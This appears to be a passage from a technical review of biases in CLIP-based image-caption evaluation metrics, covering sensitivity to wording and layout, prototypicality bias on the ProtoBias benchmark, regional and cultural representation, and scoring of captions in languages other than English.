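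Small changes in similarity matter more when many pictures are ranked against the same text. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, searched about a million video frames with 190 queries. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results considerably, and even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, compared the top 100 pictures for different versions of the same query. The lists shared 89% of their pictures when "an image of" became "a picture of", but only 63 to 74% when synonyms replaced words for age, gender or similar attributes. Some of those synonyms may have changed the meaning slightly. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that search results also get worse when a description comes later in the text, after one or more copies of "This is a photo."

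### Flips, rotation and position

Every change to the picture raised the score, and these changes had an even larger effect than most adjectives. The table gives the median changes on COCO, in percent.

| Change to the picture | CLIPScore | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped upside down | +6.9 | +6.8 |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Object at bottom right instead of top left | +8.3 | +8.6 |

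"There is a dog" is as true of an upside-down photograph as of the original, so the two pictures are equivalent for this caption. They would not be equivalent if the caption said what is above what, or if the picture contained writing that became unreadable upside down. An upside-down picture also looks odd, which might affect a metric's score. Agarwal and colleagues reply that blurring the pictures also makes them look less natural, but changed scores much less. However, blur is a poor test of whether an odd arrangement matters, because it removes detail and leaves the arrangement intact.

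The direction of the effect is harder to explain than its size. CLIP was trained on far more upright photographs than upside-down ones, so we would expect flipping to lower the score. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) found that rotating a few objects did lower their scores from a version of OpenAI's CLIP. It is also odd that five metrics with very different designs rose by almost the same amount, between 6.1 and 7.2% in all 15 combinations of metric and image collection.

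The results for left-right flips also conflict with earlier work. Agarwal and colleagues report a rise only slightly smaller than for upside-down pictures. In the 2025 audit, mirroring a picture to move its object from one side to the other changed the average CLIPScore by 0.0%. That audit compared objects on the left with objects on the right, not originals with mirror images, so both results could be correct. Still, the flip results need independent replication.

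An effect of position has better support. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well CLIP models identify the objects in a photograph. The smallest OpenAI model they tested identified both objects correctly in 62.9% of pictures when the main one was near the centre, and in 31.9% when it was not. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 69.6%. The gap remained in artificial pictures where the object was always the same size. This bias towards the centre does not explain why the bottom right corner would score higher than the top left, since both are far from the centre. Perhaps objects look more natural near the ground, but neither study tested that.

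### Object size

The median CLIPScore was highest, at 0.621, when the object filled 50 to 70% of the picture. It fell to 0.449 (28% lower) when the object filled less than 10%, and to 0.527 (15% lower) when it filled more than 90%. However, the study's text reports drops of only 6 to 9%. Charles and colleagues found a similar peak for medium-to-large objects.

This is weaker evidence of bias than the results for wording, because it compares different photographs. If a dog fills only 5% of a picture, "There is a dog" leaves out most of what the picture shows, so a lower score may be fair. The higher scores for animals than for people may also be fair, since "zebra" tells a reader more than "person" does.

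### What a 36% risk of a ranking flip means

To estimate how often such shifts could reverse a ranking, Agarwal and colleagues take two systems whose scores differ by a gap d. They draw two shifts at random from those they measured, adding δ to the leader's score and δ′ to the other system's. The order reverses if the second system gains enough to close the gap, so

risk of ranking flip = probability that δ′ − δ > d.

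They set d to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call a gap of 0.7%. Suppose system A scores 0.607 and system B scores 0.600. If moving the object adds 0.04 to A's score and 0.05 to B's, B leads 0.650 to 0.647. With CLIPScore, this kind of reversal occurred in 36% of draws for moved objects, 28% for upside-down pictures, 18% for rotation, 16% for culture words and 12% for price words.

The researchers conclude that close systems on a leaderboard could swap places in about one case in three, but this estimate is based on draws that each stand for a single picture, while a leaderboard averages over many. If the differences between the shifts follow a bell curve, a 36% risk implies a standard deviation of about 0.020, and averaging over independent pictures reduces the risk quickly.

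| Pictures averaged | Risk of a reversal at a gap of 0.007 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.02% |

Real averages seem steadier than the 36% suggests. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* compared generators by their average CLIPScores over 1,000 prompts, using three seeds. Two generators whose averages differed by 0.4 to 0.6% kept the same order with every seed. Another pair, whose averages differed by less than 0.1% with two of the seeds, changed order between seeds.

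Averaging does not remove shifts that consistently favour one system, such as an offset. If the word "African" lowers a caption's score by 7%, a score of 0.60 falls by 0.042. A captioner that used the word in one more of every six captions than its rival did would therefore lose a lead of 0.007. That could matter for a collection of African photographs, but would hardly matter for COCO.

The study also puts the risk at over 70% in many cases when the gap is 0.3%. That is impossible because δ and δ′ come from the same set of shifts, so each is equally likely to be the larger and the risk cannot exceed 50%.

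### Invariance-calibrated scoring

Agarwal and colleagues propose to correct the scores without retraining the metric. For each image x and caption c, they apply a family T of harmless changes, such as the layout changes, and take the median absolute change in score, Δ(x, c; T). The corrected score is

corrected score = S(x, c) − λ × Σ w(T) × Δ(x, c; T),

where S is the original score, w(T) is the weight of each family and λ sets the strength of the correction. They choose λ so that the correlation with UMIC and FLEUR falls by no more than 0.01. For CLIPScore, λ is about 0.45.

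They report that this reduced CLIPScore's median sensitivity to layout from 5.4% to 2.7% and its sensitivity to wording from 3.2% to 2.0%. The risk that moving objects would flip a ranking fell from 36% to 15%. Agreement with human preferences between captions changed by less than one percentage point on three test sets.

It is unclear how the formula achieves this. Suppose a picture scores 0.60 and its upside-down version scores 0.64. Flipping either one produces the other, so Δ is 0.04 for both. With λ at 0.45 and a weight of 1, the formula subtracts 0.018 from each score, leaving 0.582 and 0.622, which are still 0.04 apart. If a family includes several changes, the two versions could get different corrections, but the formula does not ensure that these bring the scores closer together.

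The correction also cannot restore points that a caption lost unfairly, because Δ is an absolute value and the formula only subtracts. If "African" has lowered a caption's score by 7%, the correction lowers it further. The correction also penalises pairs whose scores are merely unstable. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* reports that raising almost every pixel value by one step out of 255, which nobody can see, changed the CLIPScore of single images by about 3% on average.

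The method covers only changes that someone has thought to test. It is not intended to remove the effects of object size or category, and a newly discovered bias would need its own set of harmless changes before the method could cover it.

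## Do scores favour a typical picture over a correct one?

CLIPScore usually gives a higher score to a picture that shows a common subject but gets a detail of the prompt wrong than to one that shows an unusual subject and gets everything right. On ProtoBias, a 2026 benchmark of such pairs, it scored the correct picture higher in only 25% of the pairs about animals. Chance would give 50%, so the scores are consistently biased towards the wrong pictures, but typicality may not be the only cause.

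### Typical examples and web captions

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists use the term prototypicality for how good an example of its category something is. In 1975, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured it by having 209 English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories from 1 (most typical) to 7 (least typical), according to *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021). A metric has prototypicality bias if it scores a typical but wrong picture at least as high as a correct but less typical one.

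A CLIP-style model could learn a bias towards typical pictures from web captions if caption writers name unusual things more precisely. Suppose captions for penguin photographs usually say "penguin", while captions that say "bird" mostly accompany small songbirds. Training will then place "bird" closer to songbirds. It will also push penguin photographs away from "bird" whenever the two appear in the same batch as a mismatched pair.

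There is good evidence that CLIP learns broad words poorly. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) scored ImageNet pictures against broad labels such as "feline", using either the broad word itself or the best match among specific names such as "lion" and "leopard". They measured how well each method ranked pictures that fit the label above those that did not, on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's large CLIP scored 33.6 with the broad words and 72.3 with the specific names.

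The training text seems to cause the gap between broad words and specific names. A model trained on 14 million web pictures with their text scored 20.1 with broad words and 47.6 with specific names. The same architecture trained on a labelled collection that includes broad categories scored 38.2 and 41.2, which cut the gap from 27.5 points to 3. Xu and colleagues also found that LAION captions mention specific names more often than broad ones, except for the most specialised names. They did not test whether broad words fit typical animals better than unusual ones, so it is still a guess that the captions cause prototypicality bias.

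### How ProtoBias works

Roy, Bhatia and Eger introduce the benchmark in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. One of their examples works as follows.

1. A neutral prompt describes an animal beside a pond and specifies a single small branch in the background.
2. The correct description replaces "animal" with "cockroach" and keeps everything else.
3. The wrong description replaces "animal" with "cat" and breaks the condition about the branch.
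4. An image generator draws both descriptions, and the metric scores both pictures against the neutral prompt.

The metric passes if the cockroach picture scores higher, and a tie counts as a failure. A cockroach is an animal, so the result should depend only on the branch.

Other pairs contrast a penguin with a robin, a bean bag with a chair, or a tuk-tuk with a car. The error is always in a secondary item, such as stones, a lamp or a book. It changes the item's number, colour, size or position, or moves it between foreground and background.

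Three language models wrote the descriptions, and two others removed those that changed more than intended, leaving 8,225 sets of a prompt and two descriptions. Three image generators then drew the pictures, and two vision-language models rated each picture from 1 to 10 against its own description. Roy and colleagues kept a pair only if both models gave both pictures at least 8. The final benchmark has 45,400 pairs, of which 18,397 show animals, 12,984 show objects and 14,019 show people.

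The filters never compared the two pictures in a pair, so they did not determine in advance which one a metric should choose. However, they let some faulty pictures through. One person rated 900 pictures, half of them accepted by the filters, and disagreed with the filters on 14%. The published figures imply that this person would have rejected about 12% of the accepted pictures overall, including about 6% of those showing animals or objects and about 24% of those showing people.

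Picture quality does not explain the results. On MUSIQ, an automatic quality measure, the correct pictures averaged 76.34 and the wrong ones 76.21. A second measure, NIQE, also gave nearly equal averages.

### Religion, nationality and sexual orientation

The pairs showing people need a different definition of "typical", because no religion or nationality is more typical of people than another. Roy and colleagues count a picture as typical if it matches a common social association. They contrast Christians with Muslims and Jews, Americans with Nigerians, Indians and Mexicans, and heterosexual with LGBTQ+ people. They combine these groups with words about wealth, intellect, morality, power and civility.

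For a positive word such as "rich", the typical picture shows the privileged group and the correct picture shows the disadvantaged one. The groups are swapped for a negative word such as "uneducated". A metric that fails on "an uneducated person" has therefore scored a picture of the disadvantaged group above the correct picture of the privileged group, even though the higher-scoring picture gets another detail wrong.

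One such prompt asked for an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. CLIPScore and three preference models (PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2) all scored the wrong picture higher. So did VQAScore, which uses the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture matches the prompt.

These pairs are harder to interpret than the others. Nobody can see whether a person is uneducated or heterosexual, so the generated pictures have to suggest it through clothes, symbols and appearance. If one picture does this more convincingly, a metric's scores may reflect that difference rather than the group. The filters checked only the visible features in the description, not whether the person looked equally "uneducated" in both pictures.

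### Why 25% is worse than guessing

Six annotators judged 900 pairs, 300 from each of three domains. They chose the correct picture in 91% of the animal pairs and in 82% and 86% of the pairs in the other two domains. CLIPScore was right in 25% of the animal pairs and in 28% and 32% of the pairs in the other two domains.

Random error can lower a metric's accuracy to about 50%, but not far below. Random scoring of 300 pairs would usually give an accuracy between 44% and 56%. CLIPScore is wrong three times in four, so it must be responding to something that the wrong pictures have in common.

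An earlier version of the study gives average scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for 300 pairs. The table shows the average for correct pictures minus the average for wrong ones, so a negative number means the wrong pictures scored higher on average.

| Scored by | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| PickScore | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| VQAScore | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.19 |
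| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Human annotators | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

PickScore and VQAScore did better than CLIPScore, but each still favoured the incorrect pictures in one domain. GPT-5 separated correct from incorrect pictures about as clearly as people did, though less clearly for animals. The result for objects is less stable. CLIPScore gave the correct object pictures a higher average in an earlier version, but it is wrong about most object pairs in the current one. The size of the effect may depend on which pairs the researchers generate.

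### What counts as a failure for GPT-5

GPT-5 rated each picture separately on a scale from 1 to 4, so two pictures could easily receive the same rating. Suppose a judge rates the correct picture higher in 50% of pairs, the same in 40% and lower in 10%. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, although it is right in five out of six pairs where it gives different ratings.

Ties account for most of GPT-5's failures. The earlier version reports the average gap between the two scores when a metric failed. For GPT-5 this gap was 0.000 for animals and objects, so practically every failure was a tie. For people it was 0.048, so at most about a fifth of the failures favoured the wrong picture. GPT-5 often missed the error but showed little sign of preferring typical pictures. CLIPScore's values are so fine-grained that ties hardly ever occur, so ties don't explain its low accuracy.

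The instructions may have helped too. GPT-5 was prompted to ignore how realistic or typical a picture looked, and the annotators received similar advice. Their results show how well a judge can do when warned about the bias, but CLIPScore can't be given instructions.

### Typicality or blindness to details?

In every ProtoBias pair, the correct picture has a less typical subject than the wrong one, so the pictures differ in both correctness and typicality. A metric may fail because typicality outweighs an error it has detected, or because it barely detects the error and the subject decides the score.

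In an invented example, a cat fits the word "animal" better than a cockroach does by 0.010, and a wrong number of branches costs 0.004. The second figure is the average drop that Lee measured in one version of CLIP when a caption gave a wrong number. The cosine similarities could then look like this:

| | One branch (correct) | Two branches (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Cockroach | 0.240 | 0.236 |
| Cat | 0.250 | 0.246 |

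ProtoBias compares a correct picture of a cockroach with an incorrect picture of a cat. The metric fails because it scores the cat higher (0.246 against 0.240), but it would pass if both pictures showed cockroaches or both showed cats. A metric that ignored branches would also fail the ProtoBias comparison, but it would do no better than chance on the other two. If the error were instead a wrong colour that lowered the score by 0.015, the original metric would pass all three comparisons, even though it favoured cats just as much.

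Researchers would need pairs with the same subject, or with equally typical subjects such as a robin and a sparrow, to tell these cases apart. Roy and colleagues report no such control. They do point out that many metrics fail specifically when the prompt is neutral. But if the prompt said "cockroach", a metric could pick the correct picture based on the animal alone, regardless of the branch.

Weakness at counting and spatial relations can't by itself explain CLIPScore's 25% accuracy, since a metric that missed every error would still be right about half the time. But with that weakness, even a slight preference for one subject could produce such a low score. CLIP's bias towards large objects makes this more likely, because the error always concerns something secondary in the scene.

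The preference could also have a source other than typicality, because some unusual animals may look out of place in the scene, as a cockroach beside a pond might. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of effect on COCO photographs by comparing the same type of object in usual and unusual pairings, such as a dog with a frisbee and a dog with a spoon. Unusual pairings lowered results by 9.5 percentage points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not reduce it. This comparison avoids one weakness of ProtoBias because the type of object to recognise stays the same, though the photographs may differ in other ways.

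### Does ProtoScore fix the problem?

Roy and colleagues also propose a metric, ProtoScore. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on ProtoBias pairs to give the correct picture the higher score. Its accuracy on the benchmark is between 0.91 and 0.98. It scores 900 test samples in 3.7 minutes, compared with 5.4 for CLIPScore and 329 for GPT-5.

However, the less typical subject is always the correct one in the training pairs, so a model could do well by scoring penguins above robins without checking any details. The test pairs follow the same rule, so this shortcut would work on them too. A metric that learned it would have the opposite bias and would underrate correct pictures of cats and chairs.

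ProtoScore seems to have learned more than a preference for unusual animals, because it also did well on Winoground, where that preference would not help. Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. ProtoScore made every comparison correctly for 64.2% of the items, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore, 7.8% for CLIPScore and about 17% for guessing. But the comparison does not include Qwen3-VL-4B without the extra training, so much of this result may be due to the original model. On TIFA160, which tests agreement with human ratings of generated pictures, ProtoScore reached 68.4%, below VQAScore's 71.2%.

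On ProtoBias itself, ProtoScore agrees with people only modestly more than chance would produce. This sounds incompatible with its high accuracy, but two judges who are both usually right will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose people choose the correct animal picture 91% of the time and the metric does so 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

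chance agreement = 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.8645 + 0.0045 = 0.869.

They would therefore agree on about 87% of pairs by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be only 3 points higher than chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be (0.90 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) = 0.24. With these two accuracies, agreement must lie between 86% and 96% whichever pairs they get wrong, so a high percentage means little.

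Weak agreement beyond chance means that ProtoScore and the annotators mostly get different pairs wrong. This is not necessarily a fault in ProtoScore, since people can miscount branches. But some of the annotators' "mistakes" may be on pairs where the supposedly correct picture is flawed or neither picture is clearly better. If ProtoScore still favours the picture with the less typical subject on those pairs, its scores reflect the benchmark's rule that the less typical subject is correct, not the evidence in the pictures. Testing it on pairs where the typical subject is correct would settle this.

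### Newer judges

Nobody appears to have published ProtoBias results for judges newer than GPT-5. *MJ1* (2026) reports average scores of 72.2% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMRB2, a general test of judging, so newer models may also do somewhat better on ProtoBias.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They generated pictures, edited one error into each, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 to judge the results. When the judges rated each picture separately with simple instructions, the error left the rating unchanged in 46 to 55% of cases. GPT-5 also rated pictures separately in ProtoBias, so newer judges would probably still produce many ties there.

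The judges did better when they were shown both pictures at once. Given a list of criteria to compare, they chose the original over the faulty version in 74 to 82% of cases. But Khan and colleagues also included edits that did not conflict with the prompt, and the judges chose the original even more often in those pairs, 81 to 89% of the time. They may have favoured the original partly because editing left visible traces. If so, comparing pictures directly helps less than these results suggest.

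Large vision-language models can also favour the typical number of parts, a bias that ProtoBias does not test. *CounterCount* (2026) describes how a model's knowledge of an object's usual number of ears or wheels can override what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tests this with pictures of 91 kinds of animal, each with one extra leg. The errors in ProtoBias concern things like branches and stones, which have no usual number, so a judge could get every pair right and still accept a four-legged dog when the prompt asks for five legs.

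## Are pictures from some regions, and text in some languages, scored wrongly?

CLIP-based scores are a poor guide to whether a picture shows a place as its residents know it, and they can favour stereotypes of Africa and Southeast Asia. They are better at checking whether an object is in the picture. Multilingual models score captions in widely spoken languages almost as accurately as English ones, but in one test with Swahili captions they did little better than chance.

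### How people in three regions judged the same pictures

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, asked people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia to judge the same pictures, and compared their answers with automatic scores. The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts, which exist in all three regions. Some were real photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday pictures taken in many regions, in which the object fills at least a quarter of the frame. Two image generators made the rest from prompts such as "car" and "car in Africa". One was guided by CLIP's image embeddings, and the other was a latent diffusion model that the paper calls LDM 2.1.

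In the first of two tasks, the annotators saw 15,300 sets of three pictures. They marked whether each picture showed the intended object, which of two pictures had an object more like the one in the third, and which of the two was more appealing. In the second, they saw 6,600 single pictures and chose the regions that the object and the background could have come from. One person from each of the three regions did each item, for 3 × (15,300 + 6,600) = 65,700 annotations before quality checks.

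People were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs from their own region as representative of it. Results for generated pictures were mixed. Outsiders more often accepted rural scenes and basic infrastructure as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia, while residents more often accepted plain objects and backgrounds with few regional features. In a follow-up survey, one annotator in Europe said of the pictures of Africa that "houses were not developed".

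Each region had 15 to 25 annotators, and only one of them judged any given picture. A disagreement over one picture may therefore be personal rather than regional. Averages over thousands of pictures are more reliable, but they still reflect the views of a few dozen people.

### Naming the region or naming the object

Hall and colleagues computed two CLIP scores for these pictures. The first compared each picture with text naming the region, to measure how well the picture represented that region. Generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be strongly stereotyped, could score 2 to 5 points higher than generated pictures of Europe and real photographs. A point is presumably 0.01 in cosine similarity, since the paper plots its scores in steps of that size.

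This is probably because the score measures how easily a picture can be recognised as "Africa" rather than how well it represents life there. People probably write "Africa" under travel pictures on the web more often than under everyday ones, so CLIP may learn to connect the word with landscapes and bright colours. This could also explain why adding "African" to a caption lowers its score on ordinary photographs.

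The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of stereotypes, because generated and real pictures also differ in style, and CLIP may give higher scores to pictures from a generator it guided. A cleaner test would compare stereotyped and ordinary pictures of the same region from the same generator. The residents' judgements still show that a high regional score is not evidence of good representation.

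The second score compared the picture with the name of the object alone. A low score was a useful sign that the object might be missing, and pictures that scored above a threshold almost always contained it. This held for annotators in all three regions. The threshold was about 0.21 for real photographs and the CLIP-guided generator, and 0.25 for LDM 2.1.

This difference causes errors if a study uses a single threshold. A real photograph that scores 0.23 for "bag" almost certainly shows a bag, but a picture from LDM 2.1 with the same score may not. A threshold of 0.25 would reject some photographs that show the object, while a threshold of 0.21 would accept some generated pictures that don't. Above the threshold, a higher score adds little evidence that the object is present.

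The result shows that the score works equally well whoever judges the pictures, but it doesn't rule out a bias between regions, such as between cooking pots from Africa and Europe. Annotators also sometimes disagreed about what counted as the object. Those in Southeast Asia rejected some generated pictures of storefronts from their region that outsiders accepted, and annotators in Africa did the same with cooking pots.

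### Ratings from 27 countries

An earlier study, *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023), found that CLIP similarity was a poor substitute for residents' opinions. In the study, 540 people in 27 countries rated how well generated pictures of ten things, such as houses, roads and weddings, reflected their surroundings. The pictures came from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.39 when the prompt named no country and 3.49 when it named the participant's own.

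Basu and colleagues then used CLIP to measure how similar each picture was to a text such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". Where naming the country in the prompt raised people's ratings, it also raised the similarity in 98.7% of cases for DALL·E 2 and 96.4% for Stable Diffusion. This is a weak test, though, because the text used for scoring was also the prompt used to generate the country-specific pictures. If the generator adds a flag or a famous building, the similarity will rise whether or not residents recognise their surroundings in the picture.

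CLIP failed at the finer comparisons. The correlation between CLIP similarity and people's ratings was 0.01 for pictures whose prompts named a country and 0.34 for the others. CLIP scores matched people's judgments of which picture was more representative in 52.4% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. When the prompt named the country, people rated DALL·E 2 well above Stable Diffusion (3.78 against 3.19), but their CLIP scores did not differ significantly.

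Some of this disagreement may be about image quality rather than geography. Participants said realism moderately influenced their ratings, and a picture can be close to "a house in Japan" in CLIP's embedding space while looking artificial. The study also provides little evidence about Africa, where South Africa was the only country with enough participants.

### Checking the lowest scores by eye

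A low score for an object is useful evidence only if the object is missing from the picture. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) checked this in *DIG In* by looking at low-scoring pictures from five image generators. They generated 180 pictures for each combination of 27 objects and six world regions, and compared each picture with the object's name alone. They left out the region to try to keep CLIP's regional associations from affecting the score.

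The measure is the 10th percentile of the scores for each object, the score that a tenth of the pictures fall below, averaged over the objects. It focuses on the worst pictures, which an ordinary average can hide. If one generator leaves out the object in 10% of its pictures and another in 2%, their averages may be close, but their lowest scores will differ more.

Adding a region to the prompt lowered this measure for every generator. For a commercial version of LDM 2.1, the low scores were often correct because the pictures were bad. When asked for a bag in a certain region, for example, the model might draw an outdoor scene with no bag.

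The CLIP-guided generator is a less clear case. It scored best for Europe and worst for Africa, yet Hall and colleagues report that all its low-scoring examples in the paper were consistent with the object. Elsewhere, however, they cite its cars in Africa as an example of content drifting away from the object. If the objects were there, metric bias could explain at least part of the gap between Africa and Europe, but a handful of examples is too few to settle this.

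The 2023 paper acknowledges that such a bias could arise even when the text names no region. CLIP may rate a picture of a large stove with an oven as closer to the word "stove" than a picture of a camp stove or a portable electric one. The generators mostly produced indoor stoves for Europe and basic outdoor stoves for Africa and West Asia. The African and West Asian pictures could then score lower even if every one showed a stove.

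### Cultural details that the prompt leaves out

A picture can contain every object named in the prompt and still look wrong to people who know the culture. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, give the example of a Hindu wedding without a sacred fire or a priest. They wrote 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries, and used four generators to produce 3,637 pictures. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

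In 44% of ratings, the picture did not fully match the prompt. Of these mismatches, 50.3% involved something the prompt stated, 31.2% something it only implied, and 17.9% both. Annotators in Japan and Iran mostly complained about implied details, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothing. Those in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil complained more often about stated details.

Nayak and colleagues then compared six automatic metrics with the ratings and found that CLIPScore consistently did poorly. UnifiedReward and VIEScore, which both use a large vision-language model, correlated best with people's judgements of how well a picture matched its prompt, at 0.31 and 0.30. People's ratings correlated with each other at only 0.38, so even a very good metric could not score much higher. Giving VIEScore the annotators' instructions raised its correlation slightly, to 0.32.

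These results show that CLIPScore is a weak measure of cultural accuracy, but not that it is biased against particular countries. It could do equally badly in all ten countries, or on pictures the same generators make from prompts with no cultural content. A test for regional bias would need to compare its errors between countries on pictures that residents consider equally good.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) makes such a comparison partly possible because it reports changes in CLIPScore and human ratings separately for China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. Five editing models each changed generated pictures to represent a subject in a given country, then edited the result again, five times in a row. Seventeen experts rated the image quality and cultural representation of the pictures, each judging only their own country, and the study averaged the two ratings into one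 score.

The paper reports that CLIPScore rose by 0.7% on average while the human score fell by 44.2%. The table shows each country's average change across the five editing models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Country | Change in CLIPScore, % | Change in human score, % |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.4 | −50.5 |
| India | +0.5 | −20.2 |
| Kenya | +0.4 | −17.4 |
| Korea | +0.6 | −47.2 |
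| Nigeria | +1.6 | −55.4 |
| United States | +1.0 | −54.2 |

(These figures give an average fall of 41%, slightly less than the published 44.2%. For India, the paper's text gives a fall of 49.5%, which does not match its own table.)

In every country where quality fell steeply, including the United States, CLIPScore failed to register the loss. That makes it unreliable for repeated editing, but the pattern doesn't suggest a particular bias against African or Asian pictures. The loss was also not purely cultural, since half of the human score was for image quality. An automatic aesthetic score, which doesn't take the intended country into account, correlated much more strongly with the human score than CLIPScore did (0.78 against 0.42). Much of the fall may therefore have come from visible damage that built up with each edit.

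The percentages for CLIPScore also need some caution because the paper gives values near 1.9 in one place and above 3 in another, both too high for the usual formula. The researchers seem to have rescaled the scores, which can change the percentages but not whether a score rises or falls.

### Captions in other languages

A text encoder trained mainly on English may extract little meaning from a caption in another language. It splits unfamiliar words into short pieces that rarely appeared with pictures in its training data, especially if that data included only English captions. The embedding then depends heavily on any familiar words, such as a name or an international word like "pizza", so two captions with opposite meanings can get similar scores. Text in non-Latin scripts also tends to split into more pieces, so it reaches CLIP's limit of 77 tokens sooner.

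Multilingual CLIP models address this with a text encoder trained on many languages. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, tested a large model of this kind trained on 5 billion image-text pairs from LAION. They also fine-tuned it on captions in many languages and on human ratings of caption quality. For test data, they machine-translated English captions into nine languages and filtered out poor translations.

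The first test measured agreement with human ratings, as a rank correlation times 100. The second measured how often the correct caption scored higher than one with a small error, such as a wrong number or spatial relation. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows six of the ten languages, and the scores for the other four fall within the same range.

| Language | Agreement with people, original model | Agreement, fine-tuned | Accuracy on small errors, original model, % | Accuracy, fine-tuned, % |
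|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.4 | 84.1 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| Spanish | 81.8 | 83.5 | 65.6 | 67.9 |
| Dutch | 81.4 | 83.8 | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| Chinese | 80.8 | 83.1 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| Russian | 80.7 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| Korean | 80.0 | 83.1 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

The gaps between languages are small for overall caption quality, and fine-tuning narrows them further. Supporting other languages did not make the model worse in English, where an English-only LAION model with an image encoder of the same size reached 82.1.

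The gap between languages is larger for small errors. The original model was 17.6 points better than guessing in English but only 8.4 points better in Korean, and fine-tuning barely changed the difference. Translation may have contributed, because distinctions such as singular versus plural can disappear in Korean. But Chinese also rarely marks plurals, and accuracy in Chinese was much closer to accuracy in English.

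Agreement with people's ratings within each language also can't show whether CLIPScore scores one language too low relative to another. If every Korean caption scored 0.03 too low, the ranking of the Korean captions and their scores' correlation with people's ratings would not change, but a study comparing the average CLIPScores of an English captioner and a Korean one would underrate the Korean one. Researchers can check for this by comparing average scores for accurate translations of the same captions.

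### Swahili and Tamil

The languages in the table all have plenty of text on the web. Gomes and colleagues also used MaRVL, a collection of pictures and captions designed to reflect the cultures of speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. Each caption comes with two pictures and either fits both or does not.

In the easier of two tests, the metric passed if the higher-scoring picture from a matching pair beat the lower-scoring picture from a pair that did not match. Random scores would pass 83.3% of the time, because the metric fails only when both pictures from the matching pair score below the other two, which has a probability of 1/6. The original multilingual model reached 93.5% for Turkish but only 85.7% for Tamil and 85.0% for Swahili.

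The harder test used four pairs for each caption. If two of the pairs match and both of their higher scores must beat both lower scores from the others, guessing gives about 59%. The researchers also translated the captions into English and scored the translations with the English-only LAION model.

| Language | Multilingual model, % | Fine-tuned multilingual model, % | Translation and English-only model, % |
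|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 83.3 | 81.2 |
| Mandarin | 80.1 | 81.3 | 79.9 |
| Swahili | 65.3 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Tamil | 74.7 | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| Turkish | 87.0 | 86.0 | 79.1 |

Translating the Tamil captions raised accuracy by 10.6 points while the pictures stayed the same, so unfamiliar pictures can't have been the main problem. The multilingual model probably represented the Tamil text poorly. The Swahili errors are harder to explain because accuracy stayed low after translation. The cause could be the translations, the pictures or the captions themselves, since a caption written for two pictures may not describe either one well.

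Gomes and colleagues conclude that using a multilingual model directly works better than translating into English. Their overall figures for MaRVL support this, but they are identical to the Mandarin figures. A simple average over the five languages in the harder test gives 79.1% for translation, 78.7% for the fine-tuned model and 77.9% for the original, so neither approach is clearly better overall. On this evidence, translation is the safer choice for Tamil and Swahili, but it scores about 8 points lower for Turkish.

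### Separating bad pictures from wrong scores

A low score can be entirely accurate when an image generator handles the prompt's language badly. Berry and colleagues translated 10,000 English prompts into Finnish and generated pictures from both versions. The average CLIP score was 31.39 for English prompts and 16.41 for Finnish ones, a gap several times larger than most offsets researchers have measured.

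The researchers compared every picture with the original English prompt, so CLIP processed no Finnish text. The low score therefore mainly reflects pictures that did not show what the prompt asked for. If the researchers had scored the pictures against the Finnish text, they could not have told a bad picture from a caption that CLIP processed poorly. Across 25 languages, scores from ImageReward, a preference model, were also lower where the generator's uncertainty was higher.

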